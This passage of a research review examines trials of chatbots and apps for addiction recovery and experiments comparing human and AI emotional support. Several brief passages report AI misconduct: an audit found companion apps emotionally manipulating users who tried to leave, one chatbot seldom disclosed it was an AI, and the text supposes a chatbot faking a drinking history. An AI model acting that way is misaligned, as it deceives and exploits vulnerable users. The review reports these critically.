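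McKay and colleagues point out that A-CHESS, the software that seemed to do about as well as a person, is "not entirely without a human component." If someone did not use it for seven days, the app alerted support staff, who texted them to encourage them to come back. Noticing when no report comes is one of the four parts of accountability, and here a human did it. A fully automated service did less well in another trial. According to *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care*, people who had completed cognitive behavioural therapy called an automated line once a day, reported on their mood, cravings and drinking, and got tailored feedback if they seemed at risk. On most of the main measures, they drank no less than people without the service.

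The calls and the app may have helped in different ways. In *Using Causal Mediation to Examine Self-Efficacy as a Mechanism*, Brincks, MacKinnon and colleagues (2024) tested whether the support helped the 262 Philadelphia patients by raising their abstinence self-efficacy. It did in both groups that had telephone counselling, but they found no evidence of this in the group that had only the app.

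This counts somewhat against the idea that software can easily build a person's confidence. But the calls included rehearsal for risky situations, while A-CHESS mostly asked people how confident they felt, so the difference may come from what the counsellors did rather than from their being human. A chatbot that rehearses such situations with people might do better. The app group also had only 68 people, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

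*Mediators of Telephone-Based Continuing Care for Alcohol and Cocaine Dependence* (2007) found no evidence that social support explained the effect of telephone counselling. Changes in behaviour seemed to come first, followed by more confidence and a stronger commitment to abstinence. So a counsellor's regular calls seem able to help someone without giving them new sober friends, which is similar to what Rynes and Tonigan found for sponsors.

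The A-CHESS app may have worked partly by sending people back to professionals. In its first large trial, 349 adults leaving residential treatment received either the app for eight months or usual aftercare, and the app group reported 49% fewer risky drinking days. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* attributes this to greater use of outpatient treatment, not to more mutual aid meetings. The Philadelphia patients who had the app also attended 12-step groups no more often than those without it, even though it told them where to find one.

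### Forums and recovery apps

Online peers do not have to travel or meet at a fixed time. The Reddit forum r/OpiatesRecovery, where people recovering from opioid addiction post under made-up names, had over 50,000 subscribers in December 2024, according to *Self-Disclosure and Social Support in a Web-Based Opioid Recovery Community*. Anonymity makes it easier for people to raise things they are ashamed of. A forum like this has no home group in AA's sense, and a user may never hear from the same person twice. But it does have newcomers who, unlike Vincent, are real people, so a member with a year of abstinence can answer someone on their first day and perhaps get some of the helper effect.

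The evidence that forums reduce drinking or drug use is limited. *Effects of Substance Use, Recovery, and Non–Drug-Related Online Community Participation* cites research in which people in remission from smoking or alcohol use disorder were less likely to relapse if they took part in recovery communities on Reddit, and active participation seemed to matter. This resembles the finding about involvement in meetings and has the same weakness, since people who have relapsed may stop taking part.

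A trial with 558 participants had a less favourable result. *Testing support models for implementing an evidence-based digital intervention* compared versions of A-CHESS, one of which included peer mentoring and a discussion forum. The peers added very little to what people achieved by using the app to monitor themselves. These participants had mild or moderate alcohol use disorders, unlike the patients in earlier A-CHESS trials, and the researchers suggest that fewer of them were isolated. If so, online peers may help isolated people most, much as AA seems to have helped Project MATCH patients most when their friends and family supported their drinking.

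Some people use an online community to look for company nearby. The Phoenix, an American organisation that runs sober exercise classes and outings, has an app where members can post. *Forging Online Community Among People in Recovery From Substance Use* sorted these posts by topic and found that many were about hobbies and in-person events. "I need new friends in the area," one member wrote, and listed art, music and the beach. The posts do not show how many of these people met anyone, or whether doing so helped them stay sober.

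## What have AI recovery tools been shown to do?

Trials of recovery chatbots come closer to showing what software can do without a human helper than studies of online meetings and forums, which connect people with one another. There are few of these trials, and most tested chatbots whose material people had written in advance. Researchers have barely begun to test whether language-model chatbots reduce drinking or drug use.

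### A chatbot instead of a therapist's course

The best trial so far comes from a psychiatric centre in Taiwan. Lee, Liaw and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot-assisted therapy for patients with methamphetamine use disorder*, randomly assigned 99 outpatients to eight sessions of mindfulness-based relapse prevention, either in person with therapists or through a chatbot. The treatment teaches people to notice a craving and let it pass without acting on it. The chatbot group watched recorded sessions in the messaging app LINE, where the chatbot sent weekly reminders, praise for finishing each session and daily questions about their mood. Everyone also visited the clinic once a month for six months and gave a urine sample.

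In the chatbot group, 19.5% of samples contained methamphetamine, compared with 29.6% in the therapist group. Chatbot patients attended 75% of their sessions, while therapist patients attended 61%. In the chatbot group, 66% of patients stayed in treatment for the full six months, compared with 51% in the therapist group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

Forty-one of the 99 patients dropped out and gave no further samples. Six monthly samples per patient would have given 300 from the chatbot group and 294 from the therapist group, but the researchers collected 209 and 169. Counting every missing sample as positive, as drug treatment trials often do, raises the rates of positive samples to about 44% and 60%, so dropout probably didn't create the chatbot's advantage. The researchers report p = 0.003, but a simple comparison of the percentages among collected samples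 gives about 0.02, even treating the 378 samples as if they came from different people. Allowing for repeated samples from the same person would weaken the result further. Monthly tests also miss a lot of drug use, because methamphetamine usually stays detectable in urine for only three to five days.

The two groups differed in their access to the course as well as in who taught it. The chatbot group could open the material at any hour for six months and got regular reminders, while the control group saw a therapist for eight sessions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of contact may explain some of the difference in results. The trial suggests that always-available software can do at least as well as a short course from a professional. Among the 29 patients who finished the programme and answered a questionnaire, 76% agreed that the chatbot had made them feel someone cared,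 but the questionnaire did not include patients who had left.

A small American trial of software that isn't a chatbot points the same way. Kiluk, Benitez and DeVito (2024), in *A Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Program for Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 90 people to a digital course of CBT, CBT with a clinician or usual care. Over eight months, abstinence rose more in the digital group than in the other two. The result needs repeating because each group had only about 30 people and only half of those assigned to a clinician completed treatment.

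In one trial, adding messages from peers to automated text messages did not reduce methamphetamine use any further. The trial, reviewed with 14 other studies in *Digital health interventions for people who use methamphetamine* (Fletcher, Freestone and colleagues, 2026), included 286 men who have sex with men and were not in treatment. One group received both kinds of message, another received only automated messages, and a third only answered weekly questions about their drug use. Methamphetamine use fell in all three groups. The reviewers think the weekly questions may themselves have worked as a treatment, which would hide any benefit of the messages.

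### Software added to treatment

Other trials add software to professional care. In *Efficacy of A Virtual Agent–Based Digital Intervention (Echo App V2.0)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 93 people hospitalized in China for alcohol use disorder received the usual four weeks of medication, exercise and education. About half also had ten sessions with Echo, an animated therapist on a hospital tablet. Echo speaks aloud, using only lines its developers wrote beforehand.

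A month after leaving hospital, 48.9% of the Echo group had relapsed, compared with 69.6% of the usual-care group. The researchers counted patients they could not reach as relapsed. If the missing usual-care patients had stayed sober and the missing Echo patients had relapsed, the gap (48.9% against 63.0%) would no longer be statistically significant. At three months, the relapse rates were almost identical, at 72.3% and 73.9%.

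Patients lost access to Echo at discharge, which may be why the benefit faded. They lost the hospital's staff and routine at about the same time, so the trial can't show whether keeping the app would have helped. Cravings rose less in the Echo group and were still about two points lower on a ten-point scale at three months, by which time the two groups' relapse rates had converged. This is weak evidence against the idea that reducing craving is enough to prevent drinking.

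A-CHESS, the app that did about as well as telephone counsellors in Philadelphia, was less useful for opioid addiction. In *Effects of bundling medication for opioid use*, 414 outpatients taking methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone received either medication alone or medication and the app for 16 months. Abstinence from illicit opioids did not differ overall between the two groups (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.33). Medication already helps these patients a great deal, so an app has less room to improve their results.

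### Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot for depression and anxiety before its developers adapted it for substance use. It delivers CBT exercises in a conversational style and tracks mood. The first study, *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)* by Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021), had no control group. Muoio notes in *Mental health chatbot Woebot could be adapted to tackle substance use* that only about half of the study's 101 participants completed the final survey.

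*A randomized controlled trial of a therapeutic relational agent* later compared eight weeks of Woebot with a waiting list in 180 American adults who had screened positive for substance misuse in the summer of 2020. Participants initially averaged about 30 occasions of drinking or drug use a month. The Woebot group cut this by 9.1 occasions and the waiting-list group by 3.3 (p = 0.039). Other measures of substance use and mood did not differ significantly between the groups. Comparison with a waiting list exaggerates a treatment's benefit, as it did for the online alcohol programmes, so the true benefit may be smaller.

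A larger trial compared Woebot with a tougher control, weekly digital fact sheets about alcohol and drugs. Syfrah (2021), a website that copies the official trial registry, lists 258 participants and an end date of August 2023. The registry posted results in October 2024, but the two papers linked to the entry cover only the trial's plan and its efforts to screen out fraudulent participants.

### Chatbots for quitting smoking

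Smoking has attracted the most chatbot trials. *A systematic review of chatbot-assisted interventions for substance use* found 28 studies, 13 of which tested effectiveness with an experiment or something close to one, and all 13 reported a significant benefit. Even if every chatbot worked and every study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all 13 would find a significant benefit only about one time in 18 (0.8 to the power of 13 is 0.055). Unsuccessful trials have probably gone unpublished, or researchers have highlighted whichever outcomes improved. Some of the benefits are also tiny, such as a rise of 0.1 points in smokers' confidence about quitting.

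One of the stronger results in the review comes from a trial that checked smokers' reports with a biological test. In that trial, 26% of smokers given a chatbot had quit, compared with 18.8% of the control group (odds ratio 1.52, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.31). Smokers who use a chatbot probably have a somewhat better chance of quitting.

These trials mostly predate language models. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave 23 smokers access to BeFreeBot, which runs on an OpenAI model and answers by text message. The researchers instructed it to act as an empathetic counsellor and gave it official guidance on quitting. After four weeks, seven of the 23 (30%) said they had not smoked in the past week. The study had no control group and no test to confirm their answers. Participants also received one or two automated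 messages a day from a separate texting programme, so the chatbot's contribution is unknown.

The study provides more evidence about how the chatbot behaved. None of its 328 replies contradicted the official guidelines, and 99% stayed on the subject of smoking. It was supposed to introduce itself as an AI counsellor, but did so in only seven of 16 conversations. It recommended peer support to 11 of the 16 people who texted it, though the researchers did not check whether anyone followed this advice. Seven of 19 participants said they would prefer an AI counsellor to a human one.

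### Suzy, a chatbot for the hours between appointments

Suzy is the most relevant project for people who already have human helpers, because its developers designed it around the work of peer recovery coaches. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it in three stages.

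In 2021, researchers interviewed 12 health professionals, including five health coaches, and eight patients who had used drugs. The interviews led to a rule-based Telegram chatbot with seven functions. It stored contact details for the patient's care team, sent appointment reminders, helped set goals, checked in about drug use and cravings, taught ways to ride out an urge, listed local services such as support groups, and gave emergency numbers.

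Eight patients then tried Suzy in one-hour video sessions in 2022. They worked through 12 tasks, such as finding a nearby support group, and all but one finished them. Seven of the eight made at least one mistake, usually by pressing the wrong menu button. The program scored 93 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is the benchmark. The score shows that patients found it easy and pleasant to use for an hour with a researcher watching, but not whether they would open it alone after a bad day.

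The patient interviews are more useful than the score. One patient liked that Suzy was available at ten at night, when a case manager and therapist might not reply. Another missed a goal, thought "Oh, I let Suzy down," and was relieved by Suzy's response. This is a small piece of evidence that people can feel accountable to software, even to a menu of scripted replies. But patients wanted Suzy to supplement their counsellors, case managers and sponsors, not replace them. One said, "I want to speak to somebody that has been in my shoes."

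OpenAI launched ChatGPT while the team was finishing these tests, and the developers rebuilt Suzy with language models. Five peer recovery coaches worked on the new version in 2024. They doubted the value of two functions that the earlier interviews had suggested, because patients already had their care team's numbers in their phones and the structured goal-setting exercise might confuse people who had learned to set goals another way. The coaches also recommended local groups and programmes that a language model might not know about. The new Suzy can help a patient decide what to raise at an appointment and rehearse the conversation.

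Only experts had tested the language-model version when the paper came out, and the paper does not claim that either version reduces drug use. A trial of the language-model version could provide the first evidence of whether it does. FindATrial's *AI chatbot support for substance use recovery* describes a 12-week study by Dimagi, the company that built Suzy, of patients taking medication for opioid use disorder at Massachusetts General Hospital. The trial will measure drug use, appointment attendance and patients' confidence in their recovery. *A Chatbot To Support Substance Use Recovery*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 55 participants and an end date of 30 August 2026. No results have appeared yet. The entry lists the chatbot as the only intervention, so the trial may have no comparison group. Without one, it could not separate the chatbot's effect from that of the medication.

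### Withdrawal, overdose and dosing

Chatbots for addiction have to handle dangers that general mental health apps seldom face. Someone who drinks heavily every day and stops suddenly can have seizures, so encouraging them to quit tonight may be dangerous. A person who has been off opioids for some weeks loses tolerance, and their old dose can kill them. Buprenorphine, a common treatment for opioid addiction, can bring on severe withdrawal if a patient takes the first dose too soon after using. Users may also ask how to get drugs or hide them. Comulada and her co-authors concluded that in such cases a chatbot should send people to medical help and not give medical advice itself.

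Suzy's developers first used a single program to sort all incoming messages, but its decisions about risk did not match experts' well enough. They replaced it with a separate model that screens each message first. An urgent message gets a scripted reply explaining how to reach a person, an unclear one gets a follow-up question, and the rest go to the ordinary chatbot. To train this model, four experts each read 50 messages based on real patients' questions and decided whether Suzy should respond with a safety warning. Each expert read different messages, so the exercise could not measure how often they would agree. They did differ in how much risk they would tolerate, and the team chose the more cautious approach. The paper gives no error rate for the finished model.

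Trials have not reported serious harm from these tools, but this is limited reassurance because the trials screened or supervised their participants. The larger Woebot trial excluded anyone with a history of delirium tremens (a dangerous form of alcohol withdrawal), an opioid overdose or suicide attempt in the past year, or opioid misuse without medication. Echo's patients were in hospital, and the BeFreeBot researchers read the conversations at least twice a week. An app that anyone can download has none of these protections unless its developers add them.

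### Predicting a lapse and writing the message

The Wisconsin project aims to detect the risk of drinking before the user asks for help. Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, plan to follow 304 adults with alcohol use disorder for 17 weeks. Participants will answer questions on their phones every day and share their location. A statistical model will use this information to estimate their chance of drinking in the next 24 hours and identify what is raising or lowering it, such as stress or time spent in risky places. A language model will then turn the estimate into a short daily message.

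The prediction model was trained on about 300,000 observations of 146 people and has an area under the curve above 0.90. This means it would rate a randomly chosen period before a lapse as riskier than a randomly chosen period without a lapse more than 90% of the time. It can still give many false alarms because most days pass without a drink. Suppose, as an invented example, that people lapse on 50 days out of 1,000, and that the model flags 80% of those days and 15% of the others. It would flag 40 lapse days and about 142 safe ones, so fewer than one in four warnings would be right. Messages about risk therefore need to be useful even to people who were not going to drink.

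The trial tests what such a message should contain. Each of four elements is either present or absent: the person's estimated risk and its trend, an important reason for it, a suggested activity for the day, and a tone that matches the person's preferences. That makes 16 versions, with 19 people each. The researchers can use every participant to test each element, comparing the 152 people who get it with the 152 who don't. The main outcome is the number of days on which people engage with the messages, and trust in the system and days of drinking are secondary. Every participant uses the monitoring system, so the trial can show which messages work better than others but not whether the system is better than nothing.

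ChatThero, a language-model counsellor for addiction, was trained on simulated patients, which let it practise difficult conversations without risk to anyone. Tests with simulated patients can show that a chatbot holds a good counselling conversation and that the patient sounds more motivated by the end, which is a reason to try it with real patients. They can't show whether it helps people stop using, or cope afterwards when they meet a friend who sells to them, so trials with real patients are still needed.

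Two other projects are at an early stage. Boston Medical Center is recruiting 100 people to test an animated smartphone agent meant to keep patients on buprenorphine (DecenTrialz, *Sustaining Recovery for People on Opioid Agonist Treatment With Conversational Agents*). In Germany, Kammler-Sücker, Heizmann and colleagues plan to use language models in virtual reality, where people with alcohol use disorder practise facing things that make them want to drink (*Virtual Reality Therapy Assistants for Adjunctive Cue Exposure Training*, 2026). Their first study will test only whether the technology works.

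### What sellers claim

Companies also sell apps as AI sobriety coaches or AI sponsors. Buyers are likely to infer from these names that the app helps people stop drinking and that it does what a sponsor does. The evidence from trials addresses only the first claim, and only for the particular programs tested. A good result for Woebot's CBT exercises does not show whether another app that combines a language model with a sobriety counter works.

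Sellers can also choose the most flattering number from a real trial. Woebot Health announced the 180-person trial under the title *New RCT Shows Woebot Reduced Problematic Substance Use Occasions By One Third*. Woebot users did have 9.1 fewer occasions, down from about 30, which is nearly a third. But people on the waiting list cut down by about 11% without Woebot, so the difference between the groups was 5.8 occasions, or about 19%.

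Figures for people who finish a programme can mislead even more. Fletcher's review describes Affect, an app for methamphetamine users that combines rewards for clean saliva tests with counselling from human staff. One month after the programme, 56% of those who answered a survey said they had not used methamphetamine in the past 30 days. Only 16 people answered, so the 56% represents nine people, or 18% of the 49 who enrolled. The true figure could be higher, since some of those who didn't answer may also have stopped.

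### How patients use recovery apps

Many people use these tools a lot at first and then stop. Half of the smokers who texted BeFreeBot did so only in the first two weeks, and conversations spanned an average of about four days of the month. Fletcher and colleagues found dropout rates between 7.3% and 67.7% in their 15 studies. In one, 37% of the people given an online programme never completed a module. In another, 11.5% of patients had stopped using the Chinese app WonderLab Harbor after eight weeks, and 55.8% after 40. Patients used its rewards and brain-training exercises more than its therapy sessions.

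By contrast, 39 of Echo's 47 patients completed all ten sessions. They were in hospital with a tablet and a timetable, and a clinician checked every week which sessions they had done. This completion rate fits the supportive accountability model, but it could also be because patients on a ward have little else to do.

Having a human contact doesn't guarantee that people will keep taking part, though. DynamiCare Health, another programme in Fletcher's review, paired an app for saliva tests and CBT with weekly video calls from a guide who was in recovery. Only 15 of the 28 people who enrolled started using it. On average they completed about six of their 12 calls and 35% of their drug tests.

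### Did anyone measure human contact?

The table covers the chatbots and newer AI systems that have a completed or planned study in patients, plus DynamiCare Health because it measured social support.

| Tool | Technology | Human role | Comparator | Outcome | Sponsor, meetings or social network measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese methamphetamine chatbot (99 people) | Chatbot with recorded lessons | Monthly clinic visits | Same course from therapists | Positive urine tests: 19.5% v 29.6% | No |
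| Echo (93) | Scripted animated therapist | Hospital staff | Usual hospital care | Relapse: 48.9% v 69.6% at one month, 72.3% v 73.9% at three | No |
| Woebot (180) | Automated CBT chatbot | None | Waiting list | 9.1 v 3.3 fewer occasions of use a month | Not among the main results |
| BeFreeBot (23) | Language model | Researchers read the conversations | None | 30% reported a week without smoking | No, though it recommended peer support |
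| Suzy, first version (8) | Rule-based chatbot | Meant to support a care team | None | Usability score of 93 out of 100 | No |
| Suzy, new version (55) | Language model | Clinic treatment | None listed | No results yet | Not among the stated aims |
| Wisconsin messages (304 planned) | Prediction model and language model | None in the messages | 16 versions of the message | No results yet | Not among the main outcomes |
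| DynamiCare Health (28) | App with drug tests and CBT | Weekly calls from a guide in recovery | None | 12% of requested tests were done and clean | Social support, with no significant change |

The last column shows that the chatbot studies have not reported whether their users had a sponsor, went to meetings or gained sober friends. A patient who stopped phoning their sponsor because the chatbot was easier could have the same urine test results at six months as one who found a home group through it. The trials therefore can't show whether a chatbot replaced human support, added to it or led people to it. They also can't show whether chatbots work by building confidence, which is the aim of the CBT exercises, or in some other way.

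Measuring whether these tools affect people's connections with others is not hard. The A-CHESS trial in Philadelphia recorded 12-step attendance, and DynamiCare's researchers asked about social support, although only 11 people answered both before and after using the app. Zemore's five questions about involvement in mutual-help groups would fit on one screen of any of these apps.

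## Does it matter whether support comes from a human?

Trials of recovery chatbots compare whole programmes, so a good result could come from the exercises, the reminders or the round-the-clock access. To find out whether a human helper matters in itself, researchers have to keep everything else as similar as they can. Psychologists have mostly done this with short written messages to people who were upset. They have tested whether AI writes supportive messages as well as people do and, separately, whether a message still helps someone who knows an AI wrote it.

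### How good is AI-written support?

People usually rate AI-written supportive messages higher than human ones. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) tested replies about verbal harassment and found that people felt more heard after a language model's reply (average score 5.43) than after one from a human expert (4.15) or a non-expert (4.39). They also felt better able to cope. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that outside judges also rated AI replies higher, even though the human writers included trained crisis responders. A meta-analysis cited in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put AI's advantage in short empathic replies at 0.55 standard deviations, which means the average AI reply would score higher than about 70% of human ones.

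*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes the psychologist Desmond Ong on why AI replies did better than human ones in experiments: "It has learned all the right things to say." AI replies resemble what counselling courses teach, and a program does not get impatient or tired. But the human writers in these experiments were nearly always strangers, often paid a small sum to reply. An AI reply that is better than a stranger's may still be much worse than one from a sponsor of two years.

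### What an AI label does

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and sent each of them a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also told recipients who had written the reply, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but according to USC, where the researchers worked, recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the human and the AI.

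*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers labeled each one as coming from a human or an AI. People found the "human" replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI, and they found those replies less supportive too. A sponsor who uses ChatGPT to draft texts to a sponsee might lose some goodwill in the same way.

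More recent work has found a smaller penalty. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers labelled the texts as human or AI regardless of who had written them, and a third group saw no label. The table shows average ratings out of five for the quality of the advice and for whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences.

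| Who wrote the advice | Quality, labelled human | Quality, labelled AI | Similar experience, labelled human | Similar experience, labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.91 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

The AI's advice scored higher on quality than the human advice whatever the label, and labeling either kind of text as AI lowered its score slightly. With true labels, the AI's advice led by 0.27 points (3.91 against 3.64). The label's effect did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance, and a second experiment with 500 people had similar results. The AI lacked an advantage only in ratings of similar experience, where the small human lead was also not significant.

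There are reasons to be cautious about that small penalty. The raters were judging advice meant for somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants were reading replies to their own troubles, and people probably care more about who wrote a message when it is about them. Festor and colleagues also chose the texts that had sounded most human to earlier readers, and they dropped 288 of their 931 recruits for misremembering their instructions.

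Labelling a partner as human or AI can also change how much people put into a conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied 492 students who spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with what they believed was a live partner. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, either from real students or from a language model playing fictional ones. Among people who believed their partner was human, those who got the AI's answers to the more personal questions felt closer to their partner (4.48 against 3.85). People who were told their partner was an AI felt less close than those who were told it was human (3.72 against 4.17), although their closeness still rose during the conversation. They also wrote about 8% less, and people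 who wrote less felt less close.

The AI's advantage in that experiment seems to have come from its characters revealing more about themselves than the real students did, though everything they revealed was made up. A recovery app could do the same by giving its chatbot a fictional drinking history, which might well make users feel closer to it but would mislead them about what they most need to know.

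### Choosing the listener

Outside a laboratory, people usually choose whom to talk to. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between accurately labeled human and AI replies. In the first of four studies, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 sad situations and picked a source for each. They chose the human 57% of the time but rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. The pattern held in all four studies, including one in which people described events from their own lives.

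In these ratings, people scored an AI reply only when they had just chosen the AI, so its high scores may partly reflect satisfaction at getting what they asked for. Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional event and chose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which they had. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the analysis covered 944 people.

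The AI scored higher than the human listeners mainly among people who had asked for an AI. In that group, for example, the AI's empathy ratings were 0.72 points higher than the human listeners'. Among people who had wanted a human, the AI's ratings were about the same as the human listeners' for empathy and enjoyment, and somewhat higher for satisfaction. The researchers also had a language model score the AI's side of the conversations, and its empathy was the same with both groups, so the difference lay in how people received it.

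Between 63% and 76% of participants in the three studies that included this question preferred the AI, far more than in Wenger's experiments. Shi's team suggests that people expect more judgement in a conversation than in a single reply. The human was also a stranger, and people who prefer a chatbot to a stranger might not prefer it to a friend. Newcomers to AA face a similar choice at their first meeting, where every possible listener is a stranger.

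### A fellow student or an ideal friend

Single replies and five-minute chats cannot show whether support does lasting good. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues ran a two-week trial, *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2026). According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the team randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. Another texted Sam, a chatbot the team designed to act as a caring friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

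In a trial covered by 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, and they ended the trial less lonely than a group who wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. People who used Sam, a chatbot, were no less lonely than the journal group. Sam improved negative moods immediately after a conversation, but these improvements did not accumulate over the trial.

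Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day and that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so the quality of the writing doesn't explain the result. But the students expressed far less empathy to Sam than to one another. Li suspects that the students texting Sam lacked the chance to give something back, which would be related to the helper effect.

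The trial shows that texting a peer worked better than texting the chatbot, Sam, but not that this was because the peer was human. The students in each pair had met briefly in the laboratory, were going through the same upheaval, and could become friends in person. A third of them swapped contact details at the end. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and Dunn thinks AI companions might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

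De Freitas's own earlier experiments with colleagues seem to conflict with the trial. Talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. But those experiments measured relief around each conversation, and the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. Sam's effect on mood followed the same pattern. Chatbots seem to make people feel better for a while, but there is less reason to think they make people less lonely over time.

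Brief relief may matter more in addiction than in loneliness. Someone with a craving at midnight may only need help for an hour, and a chatbot that improves their mood for that long could keep them from drinking. But it would do little about the empty weekends that make the next craving likely.

### Why a human might matter

Some arguments for human support depend on the helper having a mind, with feelings and needs of its own. Others depend on the helper having recovered from addiction, which most humans have not done.

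The argument from lived experience is of the second kind. A sponsor who used to drink every morning and has been sober for eight years is evidence that somebody like the newcomer can stop. Therapists who have never been addicted cannot provide that evidence. Whether an AI system could have experiences is an open question in philosophy, but even a conscious chatbot would not have stopped drinking. The argument therefore favours recovered people over everyone else, and experiments that compare "human" with "AI" labels don't test it. Kleinert's team also excluded anyone who was abusing alcohol or drugs.

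The Recovery Research Institute's *What's in the "secret sauce"?* describes interviews with 14 long-term members of Narcotics Anonymous, who had been abstinent for 11 years on average. The most prominent theme was coming to believe that life could be different. One member recalled finding "people like me there that used like I did" who had found a way out. The interviews included only people for whom NA had worked, and members referred one another to the researcher, so the study can show what such people value but not whether it caused their recovery.

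A chatbot could pass on true stories from real members, and these would still be evidence, because the people in them did recover. But its users would have to trust that it had not made the stories up, and they could not question the person or see them come back sober the next week.

Another argument is that support shows care partly because the giver gives something up to provide it. A sponsor who answers the phone at three in the morning loses sleep, and the sponsee knows it. This argument requires a helper who has needs, though not one who has been addicted. A program that replies to millions of people at once gives up nothing for any of them. Festor and colleagues describe an earlier finding that people would wait considerably longer for a human reply even when they could have an AI's immediately.

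Wenger's results complicate this argument. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale. They were presumably judging from the text, and a long, careful reply looks like hard work. But effort did seem to matter to them, since those who thought the humans had tried harder chose human replies more often and rated them more highly. People may learn to discount polished writing as a sign of effort once they know how easily AI produces it, though a person's phone call in the night would be harder to discount.

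A chatbot with a memory can provide part of the experience of being known. It can ask about last week's argument with a manager, which a distracted sponsor might forget. But the psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that people who talk to chatbots still miss the sense of "being known by another person", because "there's nothing there". In his view, it matters that the listener has a mind as well as a memory.

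The listener's freedom to leave matters for a similar reason. A sponsor who has heard the worst and still calls on Friday has chosen to stay, and a newcomer who expects rejection may learn a lot from that. A chatbot stays whatever the user confesses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes that chatbots' agreeable manner reduces vulnerability and risk. With less risk, the user has less to learn from being accepted. Chatbots can disappear, but for reasons unrelated to the user. De Freitas describes users of the companion app Replika who grieved after the company removed one of its features. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as having the character protest that it existed only for the user. A sponsor who did that would be going against AA's idea of sponsorship as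 a bridge to other people.

The social identity account of recovery focuses on the group rather than the individual helper. It holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and tend to adopt those groups' habits and expectations. Someone who sees themselves as a regular at a bar gives up part of that identity by refusing a drink. In recovery, the person comes to identify with sober people, for whom refusing is normal. Members of AA express this shared identity each time they introduce themselves as alcoholics.

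This could help explain why the young adults Kelly's team followed benefited from meetings without a reliable change in their friends. A person might begin to think of themselves as a member well before they replace any of their friends. But that study did not measure identity, and the NA interviews can't show whether members' identity changed before or after they stopped using drugs. Members told the Recovery Research Institute's researcher that they had moved from self-loathing to accepting themselves, and from suspicion of others to concern for them. Eleven years without drugs might change someone in those ways, however they managed it.

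The social identity account requires a group whose members share the condition, though no particular helper has to have feelings. A chatbot cannot belong to that group, but it can remind a user that they do, mark their sober anniversary or ask how the home group went. These actions could strengthen an identity that comes from other people. A person whose only contact is the chatbot has no group to identify with.

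### Why the source might not matter

On the opposing view, support works by making people feel understood, which calms them and helps them think more clearly, whether or not anything understood them. Telari, a researcher on warm and empathetic chatbots, told PsyPost that people who share something personal and feel "understood, validated, and cared for" develop a sense of connection, even with an AI. De Freitas's team found that feeling heard was the main reason its AI companion relieved loneliness. In one earlier experiment, a 25-minute conversation about feelings helped people whether they believed they were talking to a person or a program. Much of the benefit may have come from putting the trouble into words.

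None of this requires a helper with experiences, and Sam's failure to reduce loneliness doesn't refute it. The researchers measured how much empathy Sam wrote, and the students may have felt less than that. A harder problem for this view is that people's beliefs about the source are part of what they perceive. AI support does especially well when people take it for human, as in Kleinert's experiment, but an honest recovery service can't pass AI off as human. With accurate labels, the results range from a tie in Yin's experiment to a clear lead for AI in Wenger's. So for a brief message from a stranger, an AI seems to be at least as good even when people know what it is.

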